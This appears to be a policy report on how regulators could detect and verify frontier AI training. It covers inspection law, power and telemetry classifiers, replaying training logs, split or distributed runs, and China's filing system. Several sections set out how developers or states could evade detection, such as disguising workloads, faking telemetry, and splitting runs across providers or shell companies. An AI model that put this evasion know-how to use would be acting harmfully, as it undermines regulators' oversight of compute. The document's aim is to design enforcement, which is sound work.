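Police can search a building with an ordinary warrant if they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there. They could use one to investigate chip smuggling, which is a federal crime, but not a missing disclosure statement in New York or Illinois, which leads only to civil penalties.

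### Could inspectors come without a warrant?

If Congress created data center inspectors, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would limit them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business who had refused to let a federal workplace safety inspector into its working areas without a warrant.

The same ruling made the warrant fairly easy to get. An agency can show that it chose the site under a neutral general plan, such as visiting every cluster above 25 megawatts once a year, and doesn't need evidence of a violation there. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner in advance, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

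An exception covers "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect inspectors to come without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court applied it to a Brooklyn junkyard where police had found stolen vehicles. The Court held that the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit when, where and how inspectors search well enough to substitute for a warrant.

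The Court has kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. The Court reasoned that hotels needed licenses and had to follow many rules, but so do most businesses, and that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

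Data centers today look much more like hotels than mines. They follow building codes, air permits and electrical rules, but no federal law requires a license to run one. Most do harmless work, such as storing email, so a court would be unlikely to accept that the whole industry is dangerous. A law that covered every data center would probably fail at this stage.

A narrower law would have a better chance of being upheld. Congress could require a license for any cluster able to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days, and state in the law why such runs are dangerous. The regulated industry would then be small, and its rules would be detailed and specific to the danger. The industry's newness would not necessarily disqualify it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court observed that if a long history of regulation were essential, even the nuclear power industry could never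 be subject to warrantless inspection.

Such a law would then have to meet the *Burger* conditions. The government could easily show a substantial interest if judges accepted the evidence of danger, and Congress could limit the time and scope of visits. It would be harder to show that inspections without a warrant are necessary, because a company can't move 29,000 chips overnight the way a junkyard owner can get rid of a stolen car in an afternoon. The government could answer that a company can delete its training logs in minutes, but the company would reply that a surprise visit with a warrant would also prevent that.

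Data centers as a whole therefore don't qualify for warrantless inspection, but licensed frontier clusters might. Enforcers would gain little from skipping the warrant, though, because getting one might take only a few days of a hundred-day training run. They lack a statute that authorizes the inspection at all, with or without a warrant.

Demands for records could take longer. Under *Patel*, a business outside the exception can't be penalized for refusing such a demand until it has had a chance to challenge it before a neutral decision-maker, usually a judge. A developer with good lawyers might use that right to delay handing over its training logs until much of the run was over.

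### Evaluators who come by invitation

Some outsiders already work inside frontier developers, with the companies' consent. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

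In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair as far as daily work is concerned. Someone with an employee's access for months would have a much better chance of noticing an undeclared 29,000-chip training run than an inspector on a one-day visit.

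But the law requires banks to admit examiners, whereas METR has access because Anthropic chose it and negotiated the terms. Consent also avoids the Fourth Amendment problem, since evaluators don't need a warrant when the company invites them. A company planning to break the law could decline to invite evaluators or keep them away from the project. Congress could turn the practice into an inspection tool by requiring companies to give evaluators access and requiring evaluators to report violations to a regulator.

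### Making data centers report

Mandatory reporting would reduce the searching enforcers have to do to find data centers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require reports from every data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it does AI work. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a new site would have to submit estimates of its electricity use, water use and backup power at least 180 days before opening, then report every year. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports.

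Under the bill, operators could face penalties of up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures and $100,000 a day for knowing ones. The bill would also override confidentiality clauses that block the disclosures. It doesn't say which federal agency would collect the penalties in states that choose not to enforce it.

The bill covers energy and water, so it doesn't require reporting on chips, customers or training runs. Officials could still compare the public list with satellite images and investigate any large site that isn't listed. But a site just under 25 megawatts could hold nearly 18,000 H100s and complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over five months without having to report anything.

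The EU has a much lower threshold in force under its Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires yearly reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. That would include a 4-megawatt cluster. These reports, too, cover energy and water, not computing.

A second Warner bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, which is too late to catch a training run. King & Spalding expects neither bill to pass in its current form before this Congress ends, and Warner or others would then have to reintroduce them.

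### What each evader can hide

The American developer with 29,000 H100s would have difficulty hiding its building, and the permits are probably public anyway. But it can easily keep officials from inspecting the work inside, because it can legally turn them away at the door. A statute that authorized inspection warrants would make evasion at least moderately difficult. The company could still delete records or switch its chips to other work, but its own staff might see it do so.

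A foreign company that rents 3,000 chips can easily evade outside detection, whatever its budget, because its cluster may occupy only one hall of a commercial data center with many tenants. Satellite images show the building but reveal nothing about the customer. Entry would depend on the law of the country where the chips are, and BIS can check sites there only with local cooperation. Demanding the cloud provider's billing records would usually be quicker than an inspection and would reveal more.

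Satellites are among the few tools for monitoring a national government that need no permission. They will probably reveal a 40-megawatt site that a state builds in the ordinary way, but a state that hides the site has a better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. They estimate that around a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner, which roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be.

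*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not, because technicians can't reach a sealed capsule to replace a cable. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or sites disguised as other industry, more likely than underwater ones.

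A government that wanted a frontier training run badly enough could probably pay for a hidden data center, so evasion is moderately difficult at 40 megawatts and easy at 4 megawatts. Inspectors could visit suspected sites only if the government had agreed to admit them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes such an agreement as part of a future treaty.

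## Telling training apart from other computing

An inspector in a data center can't tell what the chips are computing by looking at the racks. An operator hiding an unauthorized training run can plausibly claim that the chips are being used for inference (running a finished model for users), which also takes thousands of chips. To test that claim, inspectors need measurements that differ between training and inference.

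### How the workloads differ

Each training step has three phases: predicting (the forward pass), working out how the parameters should change (the backward pass), and changing them (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass, which is about a third of the computation in a training step. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference to process the same text. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

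Inspectors rarely know how much text the chips have processed, so the way power use rises and falls is a better clue than the total used. In a large training run, all the chips work on the same step, exchange results and start the next step together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second, in which power falls by roughly 30 percent while the chips communicate. Inference usually has no such cycle, because users' requests arrive at random.

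Memory use is another clue. A training job has to keep gradients and optimizer state in memory as well as the model's parameters, which affects how memory fills at the start of the job.

The largest difference is in the traffic between chips. During training, each copy of the model must share its calculated changes with the other copies, while copies that serve users (inference) can work independently. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured this traffic on two servers with four chips in total. About 1 gigabyte per second passed between the servers during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference, a 100,000-fold difference.

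Reinforcement learning blurs these differences. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts the model learns from, so for long stretches the chips behave much as they do when serving users. The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by outside experts, raises the same problem for self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. The American state laws count such refinement toward their threshold, so enforcers may have to prove the use of compute that is especially hard to recognize as training.

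### Reading the chips' own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry, the measurements that chips report about themselves, is enough to recognize training. They ran 162 workloads, including training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. These readings don't reveal the model or its training data. They used the results to build a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types.

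The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was being used for training in 98.2 percent of cases. It relies on patterns over time because simpler measures can make other work look like training. In a separate test, 101 of 286 setups that were not training had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic in the range typical of training. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when evaders who had studied the classifier used disguises that were not in the examples it had learned from.

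No test used more than eight chips, while a training run at the EU threshold needs 2,900. Detection may be easier at larger scales, though, because the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once.

The more serious weakness is that the readings come from the operator's machines. A cloud provider can trust telemetry from hardware it controls, but a company that owns its chips could send a regulator false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result depends on tamper-resistant telemetry, which chipmakers would have to build into the hardware.

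### Meters the operator doesn't control

Inspectors could avoid that problem by bringing their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The optimizer update was especially easy to recognize because it causes a brief, deep dip in power. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. But inspectors would need physical access to the chips, and probably a continuous presence on site.

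A meter on the facility's main power supply would be less intrusive. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity meter that reports every few minutes would miss the cycle.

The most effective of the eight disguises they tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale training, this type of disguise took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. If that held at frontier scale, disguising the $140 million run described earlier would cost at least another $130 million.

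These results still need testing on a real data center, because operators keep facility-level power measurements private. An operator could install enough energy storage to smooth out the cycle, although inspectors might notice the equipment. If an operator is allowed to do some training, the meter alone can't show whether a particular run is over the limit.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 clusters whose operators all say they only serve users, and 10 of them are secretly training. The detector catches 98 percent of training and gives a false alarm for 2 percent of honest operators:

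True alarms: 0.98 × 10 = 9.8

False alarms: 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

About two in three alarms are therefore false. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, 98.9 percent detection and 3.06 percent false alarms, three in four would be false. Their classifier labels 30 seconds of readings at a time, and a day has 2,880 such periods, so a regulator would have to combine many results before acting on any.

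Longer observation makes alarms much more reliable. Kimpson and colleagues set their day-long test to give false alarms for about 0.1 percent of honest facilities, which is one cluster in this example. Even if all 10 violators used the most effective disguise, the test would catch about nine of them, so nine alarms in ten would be real. But longer observation only removes random errors. An honest operator that processes large batches of documents in a regular cycle might still set off the alarm every day.

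An alarm with a one-in-three chance of being right is a good reason to ask a company for its records, but not to shut down its chips.

### Checking what a developer declares

Regulators will often start from the developer's own figures. The EU's AI Act makes providers document the compute, time and energy they used for training. The Joint Research Centre study distinguishes developers that declare less compute than they used from those that don't declare a run.

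A regulator can check for an understated compute figure by comparing three estimates of the run, based on chips, parameters and electricity use. The study treats a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a violation. But the estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly, so a developer that used 1.5×10^25 FLOP could declare 8×10^24, just under the EU threshold, and stay within that margin. A careful fraudster could also invent figures that agree with each other.

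Billing and usage records from a cloud provider are better evidence, unless the provider and the developer belong to the same company. According to the study, about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to get these records.

If a developer doesn't declare a run, regulators have no compute figure to check. The study suggests finding out who has enough chips for such a run, through customer checks and a map of large clusters. Regulators could also estimate a released model's training compute from its performance, which tends to improve predictably with compute. If a model performs much better than its declared compute would suggest, regulators would have reason to question the developer, though the developer may have found a better training method.

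### Re-running parts of a training run

Another way to check a declared run is to repeat some of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would work in four steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
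3. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer matches each snapshot to a recorded run.
4. Inspectors and the developer check, on computers that both trust, that training from the record leads to the snapshot.

A snapshot that matches no declared run would be evidence of a secret one. Inspectors would not need to check many chips. If a company used 3,000 of its 29,000 chips for a secret run, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

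Inspectors can't repeat the whole run and compare the results, because two runs with different random starting values produce different parameters even if they follow the same procedure (*SciCheck*, 2026). Short stretches are nearly repeatable if they begin from the same saved state and use the same data. According to *OVIG* (2026), honest repeats can still differ slightly between devices, so inspectors have to allow a small margin.

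A developer might also join stretches from different training runs and present them as a single run. Random checks could miss the joins, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* favors running tests that take little computing on every stretch. Secrecy also makes verification between governments harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests training records could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

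Inspectors could apply the same idea to inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records traffic entering and leaving a data center, so that inspectors can later repeat users' requests and compare the answers. The device would make it harder to move a secretly trained model out unnoticed, though it would not directly reveal the training itself.

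Shavit's system depends on secure logging in the chips, which is not yet available, according to the Joint Research Centre study. Many older chips lack the security features the system needs, and upgrading them may be impossible.

### Limiting the links between chips

A regulator could also make large training runs impractical at sites meant only to serve users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose capping the traffic between servers at about 1 megabyte per second. In their tests, text, image and video generation stayed below that level, while ordinary training used 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. A training method designed to communicate less cut the total traffic by about 99 percent, but its bursts were still far above the cap.

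By one estimate, a reasonable cap on communication between groups of chips could slow training a hundredfold, stretching a hundred-day run to 27 years. Chips within one tightly linked group could still train together, but 72 H100s would complete only about 2.5×10^23 FLOP in a hundred days.

The cap needs exceptions, because loading a model onto the chips also uses the network. At 1 megabyte per second, a model with 671 billion parameters would take nearly eight days to load, assuming one byte per parameter. The cap may also fail to stop reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the parameters. Better methods for spreading a training run over several sites could make the cap even less effective.

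The prototype runs as software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its reports. A secure version would need tamper-resistant equipment and a check that the operator had not added other connections.

### Which tools are ready

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness. These are the ratings for tools that could show or restrict what chips are doing:

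| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud usage and billing records, workload classification with a cooperative operator, rough power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion, network limits outside the chips |
| Needs research | Secure counters that total a chip's operations, proof of training from logs, chips that need renewable licenses |
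| Speculative | Network limits built into chips, runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

A tool rated "deployable" is technically ready, but a regulator may still lack the legal power to enter a site or demand its data. The tools that need research are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

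In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic tests of workload classification against deliberate evasion and no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since run such tests and published such rates, but not for a frontier cluster.

### What a regulator could prove today

With the operator's cooperation, a regulator could probably establish that a cluster had trained a particular model and estimate the compute used to within about a factor of two. It could not prove that the operator had trained nothing else, because that would require accounting for every chip's time without a secure log.

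Without the operator's cooperation, a regulator could show that a site had enough capacity for a training run. If it could attach a fast meter to the power supply, it might also show that the chips were probably training. This evidence could support a warrant request if a statute provided for one, but it would not show whose model was being trained or whether the run had crossed a compute threshold.

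No law in force appears to require operators to share chip telemetry or accept independent power meters, so any operator can easily evade detection. The California developer with 29,000 H100s would have little reason to disguise its training because it is legal, so a classifier would add little to the company's own records.

The foreign company renting 3,000 chips is easier to catch, because the cloud provider controls the hardware and can read the telemetry itself. Evasion would become moderately difficult if providers had to monitor workloads and report suspicious ones. But a classifier that only recognizes training would not help a provider check whether a workload qualifies for the November rule's exemption for recommender systems.

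Because a national government controls the chips, the telemetry and the building, it can still easily evade detection unless it agrees to let outsiders install and check their own meters.

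## Training divided among providers or sites

Customer checks, satellite images and power meters work best when one customer trains one model at one site. A developer can make these tools less effective by dividing the run. In compute structuring, the developer splits the run among accounts or providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. A provider may still see a large cluster at work, but it doesn't see the whole run. In distributed training, the developer trains one model on chips at several sites linked by ordinary networks. If the developer owns the chips and keeps every site small, no provider is involved who could report the run, and satellite images won't show a large building.

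Distributed training is often lawful and done openly. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers. The practice is likely to spread, because clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing the power and cooling of single data centers (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). Enforcers therefore can't treat a run as suspicious just because it uses several sites.

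### The comparison with bank deposits

The term "structuring" comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several deposits of $9,000 instead. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that AI developers could split up their computing in the same way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that one provider can fairly easily spot a training run split among its own data centers, but several providers would have difficulty combining their data.

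Banks send their reports to a single office that can combine them, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime. Cloud providers have no such office to report to, and no AI law in force appears to make splitting a training run an offense. But the EU and American state laws count a model's total compute, so splitting a run makes a violation harder to detect without changing the developer's duties.

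In other ways, a training run is harder to split than cash. Deposits can stay in separate banks indefinitely, but the parts of a run have to produce one model, so the developer must move data between them. Larger runs also have to be split into more parts. To stay below the November rule's limit of about 760 H100s per provider, a Chinese company would need at least four unrelated providers to get 3,000 chips and nearly 40 to get 29,000, and any of them might ask questions.

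### How providers could detect a split run

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find split runs. It depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, energy use and network traffic without looking at the customer's code or data.
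- They know who each customer is.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, using identifiers in place of customers' names.
- The developer wants its model within about 18 months.

Providers already collect much of this information but share little of it. Seferis and Fist see sharing as mainly a political problem, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. The last assumption, that a run taking three years or more will produce an outdated model, makes the task easier because detection only has to slow a secret run that much, not make it impossible.

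In the first of the method's two steps, the provider compares each job with limits on total compute, speed, and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. The compute limit has to be far below the legal threshold because each part of a split run is smaller than the whole. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, so an evader would have to split the run into more than 100 parts to stay below it.

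The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that follow one another count together, since each could continue training the same model. Jobs that run at the same time count together if they exchange more than a set amount of data. The customer is due for an inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to finish a frontier run within three or four years. For a 10^26 FLOP run over three years, that speed is

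10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 10^18 operations per second

which is about what 2,600 H100s achieve at 40 percent utilization.

Seferis and Fist consider three ways a developer might try to evade detection. The developer could train in sequence, moving a half-trained model from one provider to the next, but this changes neither the total compute nor the speed. It could train in parallel at several providers, but they would have to exchange updates, and even a thousandfold cut in that traffic would leave a large and regular flow of data. It could also disguise training as other work, but it can only add fake activity, not reduce the computing that the model needs. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement".

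This conclusion is theoretical because Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real workloads. They note that public data on cloud workloads don't represent frontier training.

### What could defeat the method

The method adds up jobs by customer, so it relies on providers to recognize when two customers are the same company. A developer that rents through four shell companies looks like four small customers unless the providers trace who owns them. *Oversight for Frontier AI* proposes that providers share information to identify such buyers, and that government investigators make spot checks.

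Rahman and Tajdari also object that the defense fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool each provider. Seferis and Fist's method partly avoids this problem by flagging large jobs whatever they look like, but inspectors must then identify which customers are honest. A company that uses 5,000 rented chips to run a popular chatbot could be flagged without training anything. Seferis and Fist expect few such inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. At the EU threshold, however, the speed limit would fall to about 260 H100s, and far more customers would exceed it.

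Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a training run needed to exchange almost no data. A developer might be able to train parts of a model independently and combine them at the end, though nobody has shown that this works at frontier scale. Kryś and colleagues report that newer training methods need up to 500 times less communication, and expect that customers could probably mask the remaining communication pattern.

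Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less useful. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold.

### Distributed training so far

Low-communication methods avoid the constant exchange of results that makes conventional training depend on fast links. Each site gets its own copy of the model, trains it for many steps and sends a compressed summary of what changed. The sites combine these summaries, update their copies and continue. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's latest version cut the bandwidth needed among eight simulated data centers from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model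 across four US regions.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public training run over the ordinary internet. At least 70 participants helped train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The chips spent about 94 percent of their time computing, so the slow connections slowed training only slightly. The model is roughly as good as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

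Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, which is about half the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than 1 percent of the American one. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which together are slightly faster than 16 H100s, the registration limit Scher and colleagues propose. The run therefore doesn't show that a developer could stay below that limit.

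Training runs on smaller machines have used much less compute. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. It trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, which takes about 2.6×10^22 FLOP. No single participant in such a system needs to store the complete model, so a regulator might struggle to decide whom to hold responsible.

### The cost of staying below a registration limit

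Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a developer would have to spend on hardware to pass each threshold while keeping every cluster within the 16-H100 limit. The estimates assume ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Compute needed for equal quality with efficient training at one site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | About the same |
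| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

Increasing training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the cost by more than 120, and much of the extra compute is wasted. Combining many separately trained copies loses some of what each has learned. Small clusters also have too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. A conventional data center could therefore match the $3.8 billion model with about as much compute as GPT-4 is thought to have taken.

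A conventional cluster of 29,000 H100s would cost about $1.5 billion, based on Rahman's allowances for servers and networking, and would complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days. The evader would pay more than twice as much, wait up to seven times as long and get a worse model.

The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. A long run is pointless if a competitor can start later with better technology and finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

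T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where T is the time in years and the other terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. To finish that quickly, a developer would need at least five times as much hardware, which would raise the $31 million to more than $150 million.

All these estimates are large extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. The simulator applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. A 10^26 FLOP run would also use about 200 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B did. Rahman considers it a robust finding that distributed training can pass the thresholds, but considers the exact costs very uncertain at the upper end.

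The errors could make evasion look either harder or easier than it is. Covenant-72B compressed its updates about nine times more than the simulator originally assumed, with little loss of quality, so evasion may be cheaper than Rahman first thought. But the simulator also assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good text for the largest runs, which may be more than anyone can collect from the open web.

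### Which remedies would work

Rahman rates six possible remedies by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Remedy | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
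| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two. Bandwidth caps would have to slow home internet connections far below today's speeds to make a difference. Monitoring traffic would achieve little because most of it is encrypted, and a small site may need less bandwidth than an average American household has.

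Registering clusters by memory closes a gap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The draft counted chips at different sites as one cluster if they worked together, but an owner caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of a network. The draft also measured clusters only by speed. Some chips have much more memory relative to their speed than the H100, so a cluster of them could stay below the limit and still hold a large model.

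The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the draft now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Evaders would need about five times as many sites. Their costs would nearly double according to MIRI's article, or rise by roughly 50 percent, from $31 million to about $46 million, according to Rahman's full study. The main benefit is therefore that enforcers would have more sites to find.

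Rahman expects the burden on others to be low because ordinary research servers have less memory than the limit. A server with eight H100s is under it, with 640 gigabytes, but one with eight B200s exceeds it, with about 1,440. Universities and small companies would therefore increasingly have to register single machines. Raising the limit would spare them this but would also make evasion easier.

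Chip tracking suits this problem because distributed training is inefficient and therefore needs more chips. But tracking misses older chips that no registry has recorded, and evaders can use these alongside newer ones because distributed training works with mixed hardware. MIRI hopes to solve this by having governments locate most existing chips when the treaty begins, which would be a huge task.

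An evader with many sites runs a greater risk of being reported by insiders, because each site needs people to install and repair the machines. Protecting those who report violations requires no new technology, as MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 research points out. Purchase records work best against the largest runs. A private company would find it very hard to hide billions of dollars of chip orders, but an order for $1.6 million looks like one from any university or start-up.

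Inspectors would have to visit several sites at once, because a distributed run can continue after losing one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated training on 1.2 million chips with frequent failures. Training ran almost without interruption when the chips were divided into eight independent groups, but only 59 percent of the time when they worked as a single group. Evidence from one site could still lead inspectors to the others.

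MIRI considers it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret if governments combined these measures. Ansari cites the sceptical argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computing in general, which sceptics doubt governments could ever have. Ansari also warns that large runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Rahman's cost figures suggest that runs at 10^26 FLOP are not yet hard to detect, though runs at 10^24 may be close to that point.

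### Who could afford it

The American developer with 29,000 H100s has no reason to disperse them while its training is legal. If training were banned, evading the ban would require it to spend $3.8 billion on a mediocre model and trust a large workforce to keep the project secret. Almost no company could accept that expense and risk, so evasion at this scale is very difficult.

The foreign company that wants 3,000 chips has cheaper options. It can easily split its rental among several providers as long as they don't compare records. This would become moderately difficult if the providers shared information about customers and their owners. The company could also buy hardware for small sites of its own. The $31 million cost is about twice that of renting 3,000 H100s for a hundred days, but a well-funded start-up could pay it if it had two years to wait. Chip tracking would be a bigger obstacle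 than the price.

A national government could afford any of these runs, and one that already holds unregistered chips would pay much less. But it would usually do better to use a single guarded or hidden data center, which is cheaper and produces a better model. Dispersing the chips makes sense mainly if a treaty lets foreign inspectors in. Evasion would then be easy at 10^25 FLOP and moderately difficult at 10^26, because the larger run would need many sites and foreign intelligence agencies might find one.

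## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

China's government relies on developers to come forward, whereas detecting a divided run means finding it while the chips are still working. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public must file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and let officials test it before launch. This filing is called *bei'an*. Thousands of companies use the system, so it provides the best available evidence of how a state reviews AI services before release. But companies have to file only if they offer a service to the public, so officials may learn little about the training run behind it.

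### Two separate filings

The algorithm filing came first, under provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. They cover software that personalizes, ranks, filters or generates content, or that makes scheduling decisions. A second set of rules, from January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, voices, images and video. Both the company offering the service and the company supplying the technology must file under these rules, as 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun. One company can have both roles. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and again for its business customers.

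The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and refer providers to the existing algorithm filing. In practice, the CAC set up a second, much stricter procedure, the generative AI filing, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Chinese lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise in 2024 described the algorithm filing as largely a formality but said the generative AI filing involved repeated tests of the model itself.

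Companies now plan for both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement, in which companies submit the first to the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the second to its provincial office.

The stricter procedure has a weak legal basis. The 2022 provisions require a notice within ten working days after a service starts, not a request for permission. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds no explicit legal basis for the in-person consultations and testing that large models now go through. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that practice had come first and formal law might follow.

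### From application to filing number

The duty to file covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The rules don't define these terms, but Pi and colleagues report that regulators apply them to all public-facing AI services, including models that customers reach through an API and models developed abroad. A typical generative AI filing has six steps:

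1. The company completes the algorithm filing online. It names a responsible employee and describes the algorithm, its data sources, the model's architecture and the product.
2. It tests its own model against the national safety standard and writes a security self-assessment.
3. It sends the provincial CAC office this assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
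4. It gives the office test accounts, and officials or an outside agency try out the model before launch.
5. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
6. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes the service's name and filing number.

Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward documents to Beijing, so practice may differ between provinces.

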